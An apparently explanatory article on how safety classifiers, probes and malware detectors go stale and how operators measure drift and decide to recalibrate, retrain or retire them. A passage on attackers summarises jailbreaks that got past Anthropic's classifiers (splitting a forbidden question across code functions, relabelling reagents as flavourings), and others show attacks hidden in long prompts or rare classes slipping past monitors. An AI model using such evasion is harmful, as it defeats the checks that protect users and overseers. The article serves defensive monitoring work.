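# Retiring and replacing safety classifiers and detectors when the data they watch changes

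## What detectors do and how they go stale

A detector is an automated component that flags inputs, outputs or behaviour so that a person or another program can block or review them. Antivirus software contains large numbers of detectors, and spam filters, social networks and companies that serve AI models also use them. Engineers build each detector from data collected in a particular period, but the traffic it runs on keeps changing, so the operator eventually has to decide what to do with it. The options range from adjusting a setting to retiring the detector, which means taking it out of active use, with or without a replacement.

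### Kinds of detector and where they sit

The simplest kind of detector is the signature, a fixed pattern that identifies one known threat, such as a run of bytes from a particular piece of malware. An antivirus scanner compares files with its signatures when they arrive or when a user opens them. A rule is a handwritten condition that covers more than one case. For example, a rule might hold every message that contains any of forty listed words. Anyone can see why a signature or a rule fired, and both need very little computation, so they tend to run first in a system. They work poorly on language. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of safety behaviour in large language models, keyword matching cannot reliably recognise a partial refusal or an answer wrapped in safety warnings.

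A trained classifier learns its criterion from labelled examples and gives each item a score. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags items that score above it. A safety classifier checks whether a request to an AI system, or an answer from it, falls in a forbidden category. It can examine prompts before they reach the system, answers after the system produces them, or both together.

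A probe is a small classifier that reads another model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes at each layer as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that run on Google's Gemini models and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

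The remaining kind of detector, which practitioners call a judge or a prompted classifier, needs no training by the operator. A general language model receives the item with a written instruction and returns a verdict. A judge handles context better than keywords do, but its verdicts depend on which model is used. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared two judges from different model families. Their figures for how often models refuse harmless requests were stable, but their verdicts varied substantially on whether an answer had complied with a harmful request, which is what a safety team mostly wants to know.

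Large deployments run different kinds of detector in sequence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier that uses more compute also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reached the second classifier. Because the probe only passes exchanges on, its threshold can be so low that it would cause more refusals than users would tolerate if the probe acted alone. The second classifier's record covers only the exchanges it received from the probe, which limits any later assessment of the separate parts.

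### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so whoever sets it is deciding how many more false alarms to accept to catch one more failure. Kramár and colleagues make this trade-off explicitly by choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted error. The weights are 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless questions that resemble attacks.

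Precision is the share of flagged items that are real failures. Reviewers notice it first, because it determines how much of their queue is worth reading. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% for removals on Facebook, a figure that carries no information about what the system missed. Precision also depends on something outside the detector, the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that consists of real failures:

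precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Take a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and run it on a million items.

| Base rate | Real failures | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

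Precision falls ninefold from the top row to the bottom row, even though the detector has not changed. It still catches 95 in 100 failures and wrongly flags one in 100 harmless items. An operator who looked only at precision would mistakenly conclude that the detector had gone stale.

Base rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages (1 in 2,000) contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% (1 in 10,000) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially. Security researchers have called this problem the "base-rate fallacy" since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson wrote about it in intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still has no clear understanding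 of how low a false alarm rate has to be. According to the formula, the detector in the table would need a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its actual rate, for half its flags to be real at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Five causes of staleness

Statisticians describe traffic by a joint distribution P(X, y), where X is the item and y its correct label. They split it into P(X), how often each sort of item appears, and P(y|X), the probability of a label given the item. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it now receives. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, but also notes a narrower usage that covers only changes in P(y|X). The narrower sense is more useful for detectors because it identifies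 the cases in which the old training labels have become wrong.

The most obvious cause of staleness is a change in the inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, which they made by inserting a harmful request into a large body of software code. One existing design, the attention probe, missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. A simpler probe, which averages its score over every token (a word or word fragment) in the prompt, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones, because one short request barely affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The correct labels had not changed. Lu and colleagues call this virtual drift because the boundary between the classes stays the same, but the probes had learned that boundary only for short prompts. The attention probe's false positive rate was 0.3% on ordinary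 short prompts and 0.0% on long ones, so an operator who relied on user complaints would have thought the probe had improved.

The base rate can change while each kind of item looks the same. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to events in the world. Prevalence counts views of violating content, so it is closely related to the base rate but not the same. If the base rate rose by the same amount, the precision of the detector in the table would rise from about 13% to about 16%, even though the detector had not improved. The threshold would then be stale, because somebody chose it for a different balance of catches and false alarms, and the number of reviewers may be stale too.

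Concept drift in the narrow sense means that the same item now deserves a different label. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), measured prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how its reviewers are trained and how they work, so measured prevalence could have risen even if users' posts had not changed. Suppose reviewers now remove a picture that they allowed in the spring. A classifier that learned the spring labels perfectly will get that picture wrong, and retraining it on the same labels will reproduce the error. Meta presents the change as an improvement, so the written standard may have stayed the same, but the classifier was trained only on the labels.

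Attackers deliberately change their methods to get past detectors. Anthropic used to guard its models with one classifier on prompts and another on answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that some testers attacked this arrangement by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and having the model reassemble it. Others told the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier with no access to the prompt. Such tricks can also make the model's answers less accurate. One cut its accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two results is worrying because it suggests that a patient attacker can find a trick that reduces accuracy less. Anthropic has since changed its classifiers, and attackers will presumably look for a way round the new ones.

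Finally, a detector can go stale because the operator replaces the monitored model or the written policy. The probe in Anthropic's newer system takes its input from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its learned weights can't be assumed to fit another model's activations. Judges have a similar problem when the model they run on is retired. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 mini on December 11, so anyone who had tuned a judge's instructions on that model has to move them to another, whose verdicts may differ. A policy change can also make a detector obsolete overnight. If a platform begins to permit what it used to forbid, the classifier for the old rule may still identify that content accurately, but the platform no longer needs it identified.

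Metrics can also worsen for reasons other than a stale detector. False positives at Meta more than doubled for a very brief period in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to a bug. Earlier that year, the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this to better measurement and reports no actual increase in views.

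### What people mean by retiring a detector

Disabling a detector means stopping it from acting without replacing it. The maintainers of ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, do this when they drop old signatures. An operator who keeps the files and settings can switch a disabled detector back on.

Replacing a detector means putting a successor in its place, often after a period in which both are available. OpenAI distinguishes deprecated models, which customers can still use until an announced date, from models that have shut down. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. OpenAI deprecated text-moderation-007, a version of its older moderation classifier, and ended access in October 2025.

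Narrowing a detector's scope keeps the detector in use but reduces what it acts on. In January 2025, Meta limited its proactive automated enforcement largely to illegal and severe violations and began to wait for user reports about the rest. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), while the prevalence of violating content stayed much the same in most problem areas. Violent and graphic content was an exception. Its prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise to both an increase in the sharing of such content and its own attempts to reduce mistakes, but the published rates don't show how much each contributed. The rate rose by roughly 30%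 to 50%, but it is so low that any overall average would hide the change.

When an operator withdraws a detector it offers as a service, other people lose access to it. In January 2023 OpenAI released a public tool that labelled text as human or machine-written, and on July 20 it took the tool down because of its low accuracy. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a set of difficult English texts, the tool flagged 26% of those written by AI and 9% of those written by humans. If a machine wrote one in ten of a class's essays, those rates would produce about three wrong accusations for every right one.

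Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool, doesn't claim that the classifier has decayed, and rules out direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) documents that researchers had come to treat Perspective as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, so they will lose a standard way to measure toxicity as well as a tool for filtering it.

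### Why operators do not keep everything

Operators could avoid these decisions by keeping every detector, but detectors cost money to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a second language model of comparable ability could double the bill. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers was much cheaper but still added 23% to computing costs. A standalone guard model also delays the user if the system has to wait for its result. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) points out that such a model requires an additional model call, whereas a probe works within the computation that produces the answer.

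Reviewers also have limited time. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which concerns attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate tools, reports far more false positives than expected. It still recommends accepting the extra alerts and having analysts sift them, because the alternative is to miss real attacks. That is sound advice for an organisation with analysts to spare. In the bottom row of the table, reviewers would go through 10,094 flags to find 95 failures. At two minutes a flag, that would take about 336 hours, or three and a half hours per failure.

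When a flag blocks a request outright, false alarms stop legitimate users from getting a response. Anthropic's first-generation system refused 0.38% of production traffic. Its successor would have refused 0.05%, based on a shadow run, in which a new detector scores live traffic without acting on it. False alarms also increase as more detectors are added. Ten detectors that each misfire on 1% of harmless items, independently of one another, will together flag 9.6% of harmless items. The total stays near 1% only if all ten misfire on the same items.

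## Measuring whether a detector has degraded

Operators learn about false alarms from user complaints and from reviewers who see them in the queue. A missed failure produces no alert, so someone has to search for it in the traffic the detector let through. The most direct method is to have people label some of that traffic. When labels are too scarce or take too long to collect, operators fall back on signals computed from the inputs and the detector's scores.

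### Auditing the traffic that got through

In a random audit, reviewers label a random sample of unflagged items, and the operator scales up the number of misses they find to estimate recall. This works badly when failures are rare, because even a large audit may find no misses after recall has fallen sharply. The detector from the previous section has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it misses 5 failures in a million items, and those 5 are among 989,906 unflagged items. An audit of 10,000 unflagged items would find 0.05 misses on average. If recall fell to 50%, the average would rise to about 0.5, and the audit would still find no misses about 60% of the time. At two minutes an item, the audit would take 333 hours.

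A higher base rate makes recall easier to estimate from an audit, but the estimate can still be imprecise. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) ran a self-harm detector on 20,000 items from internal logs of language-model use. Their percentages imply 89 real cases, of which the detector caught 32 and missed 57. An audit of 1,000 of the 19,894 unflagged items would find about three misses. From three misses, a standard 95% interval for the total number of misses runs from about 12 to 174, which puts recall between 16% and 72%. That is enough to show that recall has fallen from the 96% measured in testing, but the size of the drop remains very uncertain.

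Stratified sampling can find more misses with the same number of labels. The operator splits unflagged traffic into bands, usually by the detector's score, and samples the riskier bands more heavily. To estimate the total misses in each band, the operator divides the number found by the fraction of the band that reviewers read. Suppose, for illustration, that 47 of the 57 misses scored just below the threshold, in a band of 2,000 items, and the other 10 were among the remaining 17,894. With 500 labels in each band, reviewers would find about 12 misses on average, four times as many as in the simple audit. Nearly all of them would come from the upper band, though, and each miss found in the lower band would add about 36 to the estimated total.

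The gain depends on the score still ranking failures above harmless items. An attack that scores near zero falls into the band that reviewers barely sample. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping part of the audit purely random and by forming some bands from features other than the score. For instance, prompt length would have been a good choice for the long attacks that got past the Gemini probes.

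### Late labels and missing labels

Some labels take months to settle. Malware researchers commonly label an app by counting how many of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) cite evidence that these verdicts take about a year to stabilise, and they ended their dataset in December 2016 partly for that reason. They counted an app as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. They excluded the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew on, so their figures describe the clearer cases.

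Delayed labels distort recent results in two ways. If a detector correctly flags a new malicious app before any antivirus engine does, the app counts as a false alarm until the engines flag it too. If the detector and the engines all miss the app, the miss goes uncounted. Recall for the most recent months is therefore provisional and tends to look too high.

If a safety classifier blocks a request before the model answers, there is no answer to judge, and waiting won't produce one. A reviewer can decide whether the request looked harmful, but can't tell whether the model would have refused it anyway or given an answer too vague to help anyone. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision being evaluated also determines which outcomes can be observed. It matters when deciding whether to retire a detector, because one that prevents serious harm and one that duplicates the model's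 own refusals can leave identical block logs.

One way to find out how the model would have answered blocked requests is to pass it a random sample of them and show the answers only to reviewers. The user still receives nothing, so this can't show what the user would have done next. Blocking and flagging decisions can also skew the training data for a replacement detector. If reviewers label only what the old detector flagged, the new one learns a lot about the old detector's false alarms but nothing directly about its misses.

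### Testing in time order

Researchers can use a dated archive of labelled items to measure how a detector ages, provided that they train it only on items older than the ones they test it on. In cross-validation, the usual test, they shuffle the whole archive, train on most of it and test on the rest. In malware research, this means that the classifier trains on some samples that are newer than those it is tested on. The shuffled training set will probably contain at least one member of every malware family, whereas a deployed detector has to classify members of new families without having been trained on any of them.

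Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints to prevent this. First, every training item must predate every test item. Second, the malicious and harmless items in each test period must come from the same time window, because otherwise a classifier can score well by recognising which version of Android's programming interface an app uses. Third, the share of malware in the test data must match the share in the wild, which they estimate at about 10% for Android apps.

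They applied the constraints to 129,728 apps, training on those from 2014 and testing on those from 2015 and 2016. Their main metric was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. DREBIN, an Android classifier, scored 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 when tested in time order. MaMaDroid fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The third constraint made an even larger difference. A version of MaMaDroid trained mostly on malware scored 0.30 when a tenth of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when nine-tenths were, with both tests in time order. F1 rises with the share of malware in the test set because precision rises.

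To compare classifiers over a whole test span, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time:

AUT(f, N) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is the chosen metric, N is the number of test periods and f(x_k) is the metric's value in period k. A classifier that is perfect in every period gets 1. Over 24 months, DREBIN got 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64. But DREBIN outperformed the neural network for the first few months, so an operator who retrains every quarter might reasonably choose DREBIN despite its lower 24-month score.

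Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, object that the area under time gives a period with few samples the same weight as a period with many. They instead weight each period's F1 by its number of files, which makes the score less sensitive to a few odd files in a month with little data. But the number of files from a given month depends on how somebody assembled the archive, and a month with many files can hide one in which the detector did badly. It seems safer to look at the whole curve of F1 over time.

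Ponte and colleagues found that a detector's score at launch was a poor guide to how well it would last. They trained 30 Windows malware detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated January 2019 to April 2022. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, had an F1 of 0.99 at launch and a weighted average of 0.52 on the later files. A decision-tree model that uses hand-designed features also started at 0.99 but averaged 0.78. The dates are weak evidence of when the files were made, because they come from a timestamp inside each file that a malware author can falsify, and only 33% of the later files were on VirusTotal for comparison. The later files also come from a different collection than the training files, so some of the drop in F1 may be due to the change of source.

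*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer span, with over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. LightGBM, a standard decision-tree method, was trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed under 2% of malware from those years, 51% from 2016–2017 and 64% from 2018–2025. Its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% over the same periods.

The F1 scores in *LAMDA* fell from 97% to 59% and then 47%, with sharp drops between 2016 and 2017 and between 2023 and 2024. Malware is unusually scarce in the archive for 2017 and from 2023 on, which would lower F1 even if the detector performed as before. The rising miss rate doesn't depend on how much malware there is, so the decay is real, but its exact course over time is less certain. F1 partly recovered in 2019–2022, so a replacement schedule that assumes steady decay would have fitted this history poorly.

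*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, suggests that part of such a loss can come from the threshold. It describes each of 858,859 apps by its static contents, its behaviour when run and the structure of its function calls. On static contents, LightGBM's F1 fell from 92% to 40% in the nearer test period and 36% in the farther one. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a random malicious app scores above a random harmless one, fell less, from 98% to 82% in the nearer period and 84% in the farther one. The classifier still ranked apps much better than chance, so a different threshold might have recovered some of the lost detections. The best combination of the three descriptions raised F1 in the farther period to 48%, but an operator could not have known in advance which combination to pick.

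Regular retraining doesn't remove the need to measure degradation. The extended version of the earlier work, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) updated ten Android classifiers every month with 50 to 400 new labels. Over 30 months, F1 trended downward for every classifier at every labelling budget. They used the Hypercube dataset from *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), whose monthly numbers of malicious and harmless apps follow the 2018 constraints. When they ran some of the methods on three other datasets, the decline was mild on one and absent on two, so a rate of decay measured on one dataset may not hold on another. Researchers have begun to test language-model safety in time order too, for example with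 the JailbreaksOverTime dataset.

### A self-harm detector moved to model output

Detectors can also fail as soon as they are used in a new setting. Zhang and Ren trained a detector on 32,000 of 40,000 Reddit posts and kept the rest for validation and testing. The positive examples came from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and the negative ones from a forum for teenagers. They then tested the detector on 20,000 logged items, which included both users' prompts and models' responses. Five people labelled the logs independently, and Zhang and Ren kept only the items on which all five agreed, so the results leave out ambiguous cases.

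| Test | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Reddit posts | 96.03% | 98.13% | 1.77% | 97.15% |
| Same posts, paraphrased by a model | 69.85% | 97.31% | 1.87% | 84.23% |
| Logs, original detector | 35.96% | 30.19% | 0.37% | 99.35% |
| Logs, retrained with three classes | 93.26% | 82.18% | 0.09% | 99.88% |
| Logs, retrained with two classes | 95.51% | 75.22% | 0.14% | 99.84% |

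Recall fell by 60 points between Reddit and the logs, but accuracy rose because almost everything in the logs is harmless and the detector correctly did not flag it. Zhang and Ren's figures suggest that misses are a bigger problem for this detector than false refusals, which they present as the main problem with such detectors. It missed 57 of 89 real cases, and its 74 false alarms in 20,000 items look tolerable by comparison.

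They considered two explanations. One was that machine-written text differs from human text even when the meaning is the same. To test this, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, and recall fell to 70%. An automatic similarity score was above 0.8 for more than 98% of the pairs, but this check isn't very strict. One of their published examples scores 0.91 even though the paraphrase leaves out the writer's statement that he feels alone. Some of the drop in recall may therefore be due to missing content.

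The other explanation was that people talk to language models about far more than the two forums cover. Zhang and Ren ran the original detector on log data, had people review what it flagged, and used some of the false alarms as a third, "neutral" class in a new training set. The retrained detector missed 6 of the 89 cases and raised 18 false alarms. A simpler two-class variant, with the false alarms as its only negative examples, missed 4 and raised 28.

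Recall rose a lot even though all the new training examples were harmless, perhaps because the original detector had mostly learned to tell two Reddit forums apart and the harder negatives forced the new one to rely on the content. The new negatives and the 20,000 test items come from the same logs, so the improvement may be smaller on data from other sources. The selective labels problem also applies, because people reviewed only what the original detector had flagged.

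### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labeling the logs took five annotators per item, and few operators can afford that every week. The cheapest substitute is to measure how much the inputs have changed. The operator represents old and new traffic as distributions over a set of features, such as short runs of characters, and computes the distance between them. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It usually ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

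This is informative about accuracy only if each input keeps the same correct label and the unfamiliar inputs are the ones the detector gets wrong. A policy change breaks the first condition because it changes the labels but not the inputs. The second condition also often fails. In *LAMDA*, the distance between two years' data generally grew with the time between them, yet the classifiers did better in 2019–2022 than in 2018.

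Small shifts are also hard to detect. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when the Jensen–Shannon distance passes 0.30. By the formula, if existing traffic stayed the same and a new kind of abuse appeared that had no features in common with the old text, the abuse would have to make up at least a sixth of all text to reach 0.30. Real abuse shares most of its spelling with ordinary writing, so it would have to make up even more of the text.

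A second approach is to estimate accuracy from the detector's own confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, a fifth of the items that score 0.2 are real failures, and the sum of the scores of all unflagged items estimates the number of misses. For example, 10,000 unflagged items with a mean score of 0.003 should contain about 30 misses. The estimate is reliable only if the scores stay calibrated after the data changes. It fails when the detector is confidently wrong, because an attack that scores 0.001 adds almost nothing to the sum, however often it succeeds. The scores can also become misleading after an update to the monitored model.

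Results from Herzog and colleagues suggest that classifiers can be confident when they are wrong. They tested sixteen ways of scoring confidence to see whether the least confident predictions were the most likely to be wrong. The classifier with the highest F1 never had the most reliable ranking. Errors by one method, CADE, were concentrated among apps that closely resembled familiar examples, where its confidence was highest. When the classifiers set aside their least confident cases, most of them had a lower F1 on the rest. Rescaling the scores can't fix this because it keeps their order. These classifiers also received new labels every month, which an operator relying on confidence alone would not have.

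The third approach compares two detectors on the same traffic. When they give different yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. This bound needs no assumption, but estimating each detector's error rate does. For example, if the two err independently and equally often, a disagreement rate of 2% implies that each is wrong about 1% of the time. Kamol and colleagues found that agreement between their three descriptions of an app declines over time, which is encouraging for using disagreement as a warning.

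The approach fails when a shift causes both detectors to make the same errors. In *LAMDA*, a support vector machine and XGBoost, a decision-tree method, used the same features and training data. In 2018–2025 they missed an average of 70% and 68% of malware, respectively, so they must have agreed on the wrong answer for at least 38% of it. Detectors that use different kinds of evidence should share fewer errors, but they also require more resources to run.

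### DriftGuard's five monitors

Xin and colleagues combine several of these signals for toxicity classifiers. They track the global distance between old and new text, the rate and average score of attacks on people's identity, and the classifier's uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability of toxicity is one half. They also track predicted toxicity, as a mean probability and as the share of comments over the threshold, and false negatives, as missed toxic comments divided by all comments. Any one of these can trigger an update.

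The system was tested on two data shifts. The first test used a small language model trained on older comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset, and evaluated it on 6,500 comments from 2017. The second trained the model on Jigsaw's toxic-comment data and evaluated it on 3,000 examples from DynaHate, a hate-speech dataset whose contributors looked for hard cases.

| Quantity monitored | Needs labels or annotations | Change on Civil Comments | Change on DynaHate |
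|---|---|---|---|
| Global text distance | No | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Identity-attack rate | Yes | +0.0325 (alarm) | Not available |
| Mean identity-attack score | Yes | +0.0313 (alarm) | Not available |
| Uncertainty | No | +0.0065 | +0.2188 (alarm) |
| Mean toxic probability | No | −0.0007 | +0.1409 (alarm) |
| Share predicted toxic | No | −0.0011 | +0.1653 (alarm) |
| Missed toxic share | Yes | +0.0123 (alarm) | +0.1311 (alarm) |

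On Civil Comments, the monitors for identity attacks and false negatives detected a change that the global distance missed, but the identity monitor used the dataset's annotations and the false-negative monitor used the true labels. No signal that an operator could compute without labels raised an alarm. Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or weaker indicators as substitutes in live use, but they didn't test any. On DynaHate, the label-free signals worked except for the global distance, which fell just below the 0.30 threshold.

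The false-negative monitor divides misses by all comments, so its value changes with the base rate of toxic comments. The published figures imply that about 55% of the DynaHate examples are toxic, against roughly a fifth of the Jigsaw comments if recall there was near its 85% target. That difference alone would have set off the alarm, even with no loss of recall. Worse, because the alarm requires a rise of 0.005, a classifier could miss every toxic comment at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 without setting it off. Measuring recall with a stratified audit would avoid the problem but require more labels. Xin and colleagues also don't report how often the monitors fire when nothing important has changed, which an operator would need to know before letting them trigger updates.

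After an alarm, DriftGuard updates the classifier on 800 recent examples, most of them probable misses or false alarms. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Updating on a random balanced sample gave smaller gains in recall, but the published figures for that comparison imply a different share of toxic comments, so the size of DriftGuard's advantage is uncertain. Recall and accuracy together imply that, on DynaHate, the update also raised the share of harmless examples wrongly flagged from about 63% to about 71%.

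## Choosing between keeping, recalibrating, retraining and retiring

An operator will act on a drop in a detector's measured performance only if someone has decided how far it may fall. Once performance falls past that limit, the operator can keep, recalibrate, retrain or retire the detector. Keeping it means accepting its current performance. Recalibrating it means changing its threshold, or how it turns scores into decisions, without changing the classifier itself. Retraining it means fitting the classifier to newer labelled data. The best option depends on what each one costs and how many failures it would catch, and the drop in performance doesn't show either.

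### Alarms on the overall error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a simple alarm called the Drift Detection Method (DDM). It assumes that the correct label arrives after every decision. After i items, p_i is the share the classifier got wrong, and its standard deviation is

s_i = √(p_i (1 − p_i) / i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then compares each new sum with two levels:

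- warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

When the sum reaches the drift level, DDM trains a new model only on the examples that arrived since the warning. If the error rate rises to the warning level and then falls, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and changes nothing.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets in which the rule for labelling items changed at known points. On one of them, a neural network ended with an error rate of 35.1% without DDM and 0.2% with it. A perceptron, a much simpler model, gained little, and on three datasets it did slightly worse with DDM. DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have changed. But each class made up half of every artificial dataset, so these tests are weak evidence of how DDM would handle rare failures. Retraining on the examples that arrived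 after the warning would also work badly for a detector of rare failures. If 2,000 items arrive between the warning and the drift alarm, and 1 in 1,000 is a real failure, the new model has about two failures to learn from.

DDM averages over everything since the last change, so a long good record can delay an alarm. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, addressed this with ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length. ADWIN splits the window into an older part of n₀ items and a newer part of n₁ items, at many different points, and compares the two averages. It drops the older part if they differ by more than

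ε_cut = √( (1 / 2m) × ln(4n / δ) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

If the true average hasn't changed, the probability that ADWIN shortens the window at a given step is at most δ. If the true averages of the older and newer parts of the window differ by more than twice ε_cut, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. The first guarantee applies to each step separately, so false alarms can still accumulate over months of monitoring. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) report that current drift detectors rarely miss a drift but tend to raise many false alarms.

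### How a rare class disappears without an alarm

Suppose a detector has made errors on 2% of 10,000 labelled items. Then p_min is 0.02 and s_min is 0.0014, so the warning level (p_min + 2s_min) is 0.0228 and the drift level (p_min + 3s_min) is 0.0242. Now suppose the detector's recall falls from 100% to zero on a class of failure that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Its overall error rate rises to 2.1%, and p + s measured over a fresh 10,000 items would be about 0.0224, which is still below the warning level. The lost class would have to make up about 0.14% of traffic to trigger a warning and about 0.27% to trigger a drift alarm.

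Waiting for more data makes this worse. DDM doesn't reset its count, so the old items keep the average error rate low while s shrinks as the count grows. On average, p + s would peak at about 0.0215. After roughly 60,000 more items, the sum would fall below its previous minimum of 0.0214, and DDM would store the higher error rate as the detector's best performance so far.

ADWIN has the same problem. With 10,000 items on each side of the split and δ at 0.05, ε_cut is 3.8 percentage points, 38 times the change in this example. A version of the formula that accounts for the low variance of a 2% error rate reduces ε_cut to about 1.2 points, which is still about 12 times the change.

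A fall in false alarms can also completely hide the loss in detection. As the LightGBM classifier in *LAMDA* aged, it missed far more malware but raised fewer false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 apps were malicious, its overall error rate would have fallen from about 2.7% to 1.4%, so an alert set to detect a rise in that rate would not have fired.

The usual response is to test each class separately. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022), a survey of performance-based alarms, includes the Drift Detection Method for Online Class Imbalance (DDM-OCI), which applies a test like DDM's to recall on the rare class. Linear Four Rates, also in the survey, monitors recall, precision and the two corresponding rates for harmless items. The idea is older than DDM. Gama and colleagues cite work by Ralf Klinkenberg that tracked accuracy, recall and precision separately, and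 they note that it needed feedback on true labels and had many parameters to tune.

A total loss of recall is easy to detect. If a classifier's recall on a class is 95%, the probability that it misses three examples in a row is 1 in 8,000. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 randomly chosen items should contain three examples of the class. Partial losses take much longer to detect. If recall falls from 95% to 80%, the gap reaches three standard deviations after about 19 examples. Finding that many by random labelling would mean reading about 19,000 items, which would take about 633 hours at two minutes an item.

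Someone also has to define the classes in advance. A recall test for weapons requests can miss that the classifier no longer catches any requests of one rare kind, for the same reason that DDM misses the loss of a small class. Using narrower classes helps, but it leaves fewer failures in each class and adds more tests that can raise false alarms. With twenty classes, the operator would have to run each test at a twentieth of the false alarm rate to keep the total unchanged.

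### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test controls false alarms only if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that an operator can check after every item. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ, however long the test runs.

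They also changed what the alarm is about. A shift in the data can leave a model's performance intact, and an alarm about such a shift wastes time and money. Their test compares the model's risk, meaning its average loss, before and after deployment. It raises an alarm only if the risk has risen by more than a tolerance that the operator chose beforehand. It works in three steps:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound U on the original risk from a labelled holdout sample.
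2. After each new label, update a lower confidence bound L on the live risk. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε_tol, where ε_tol is the tolerance.

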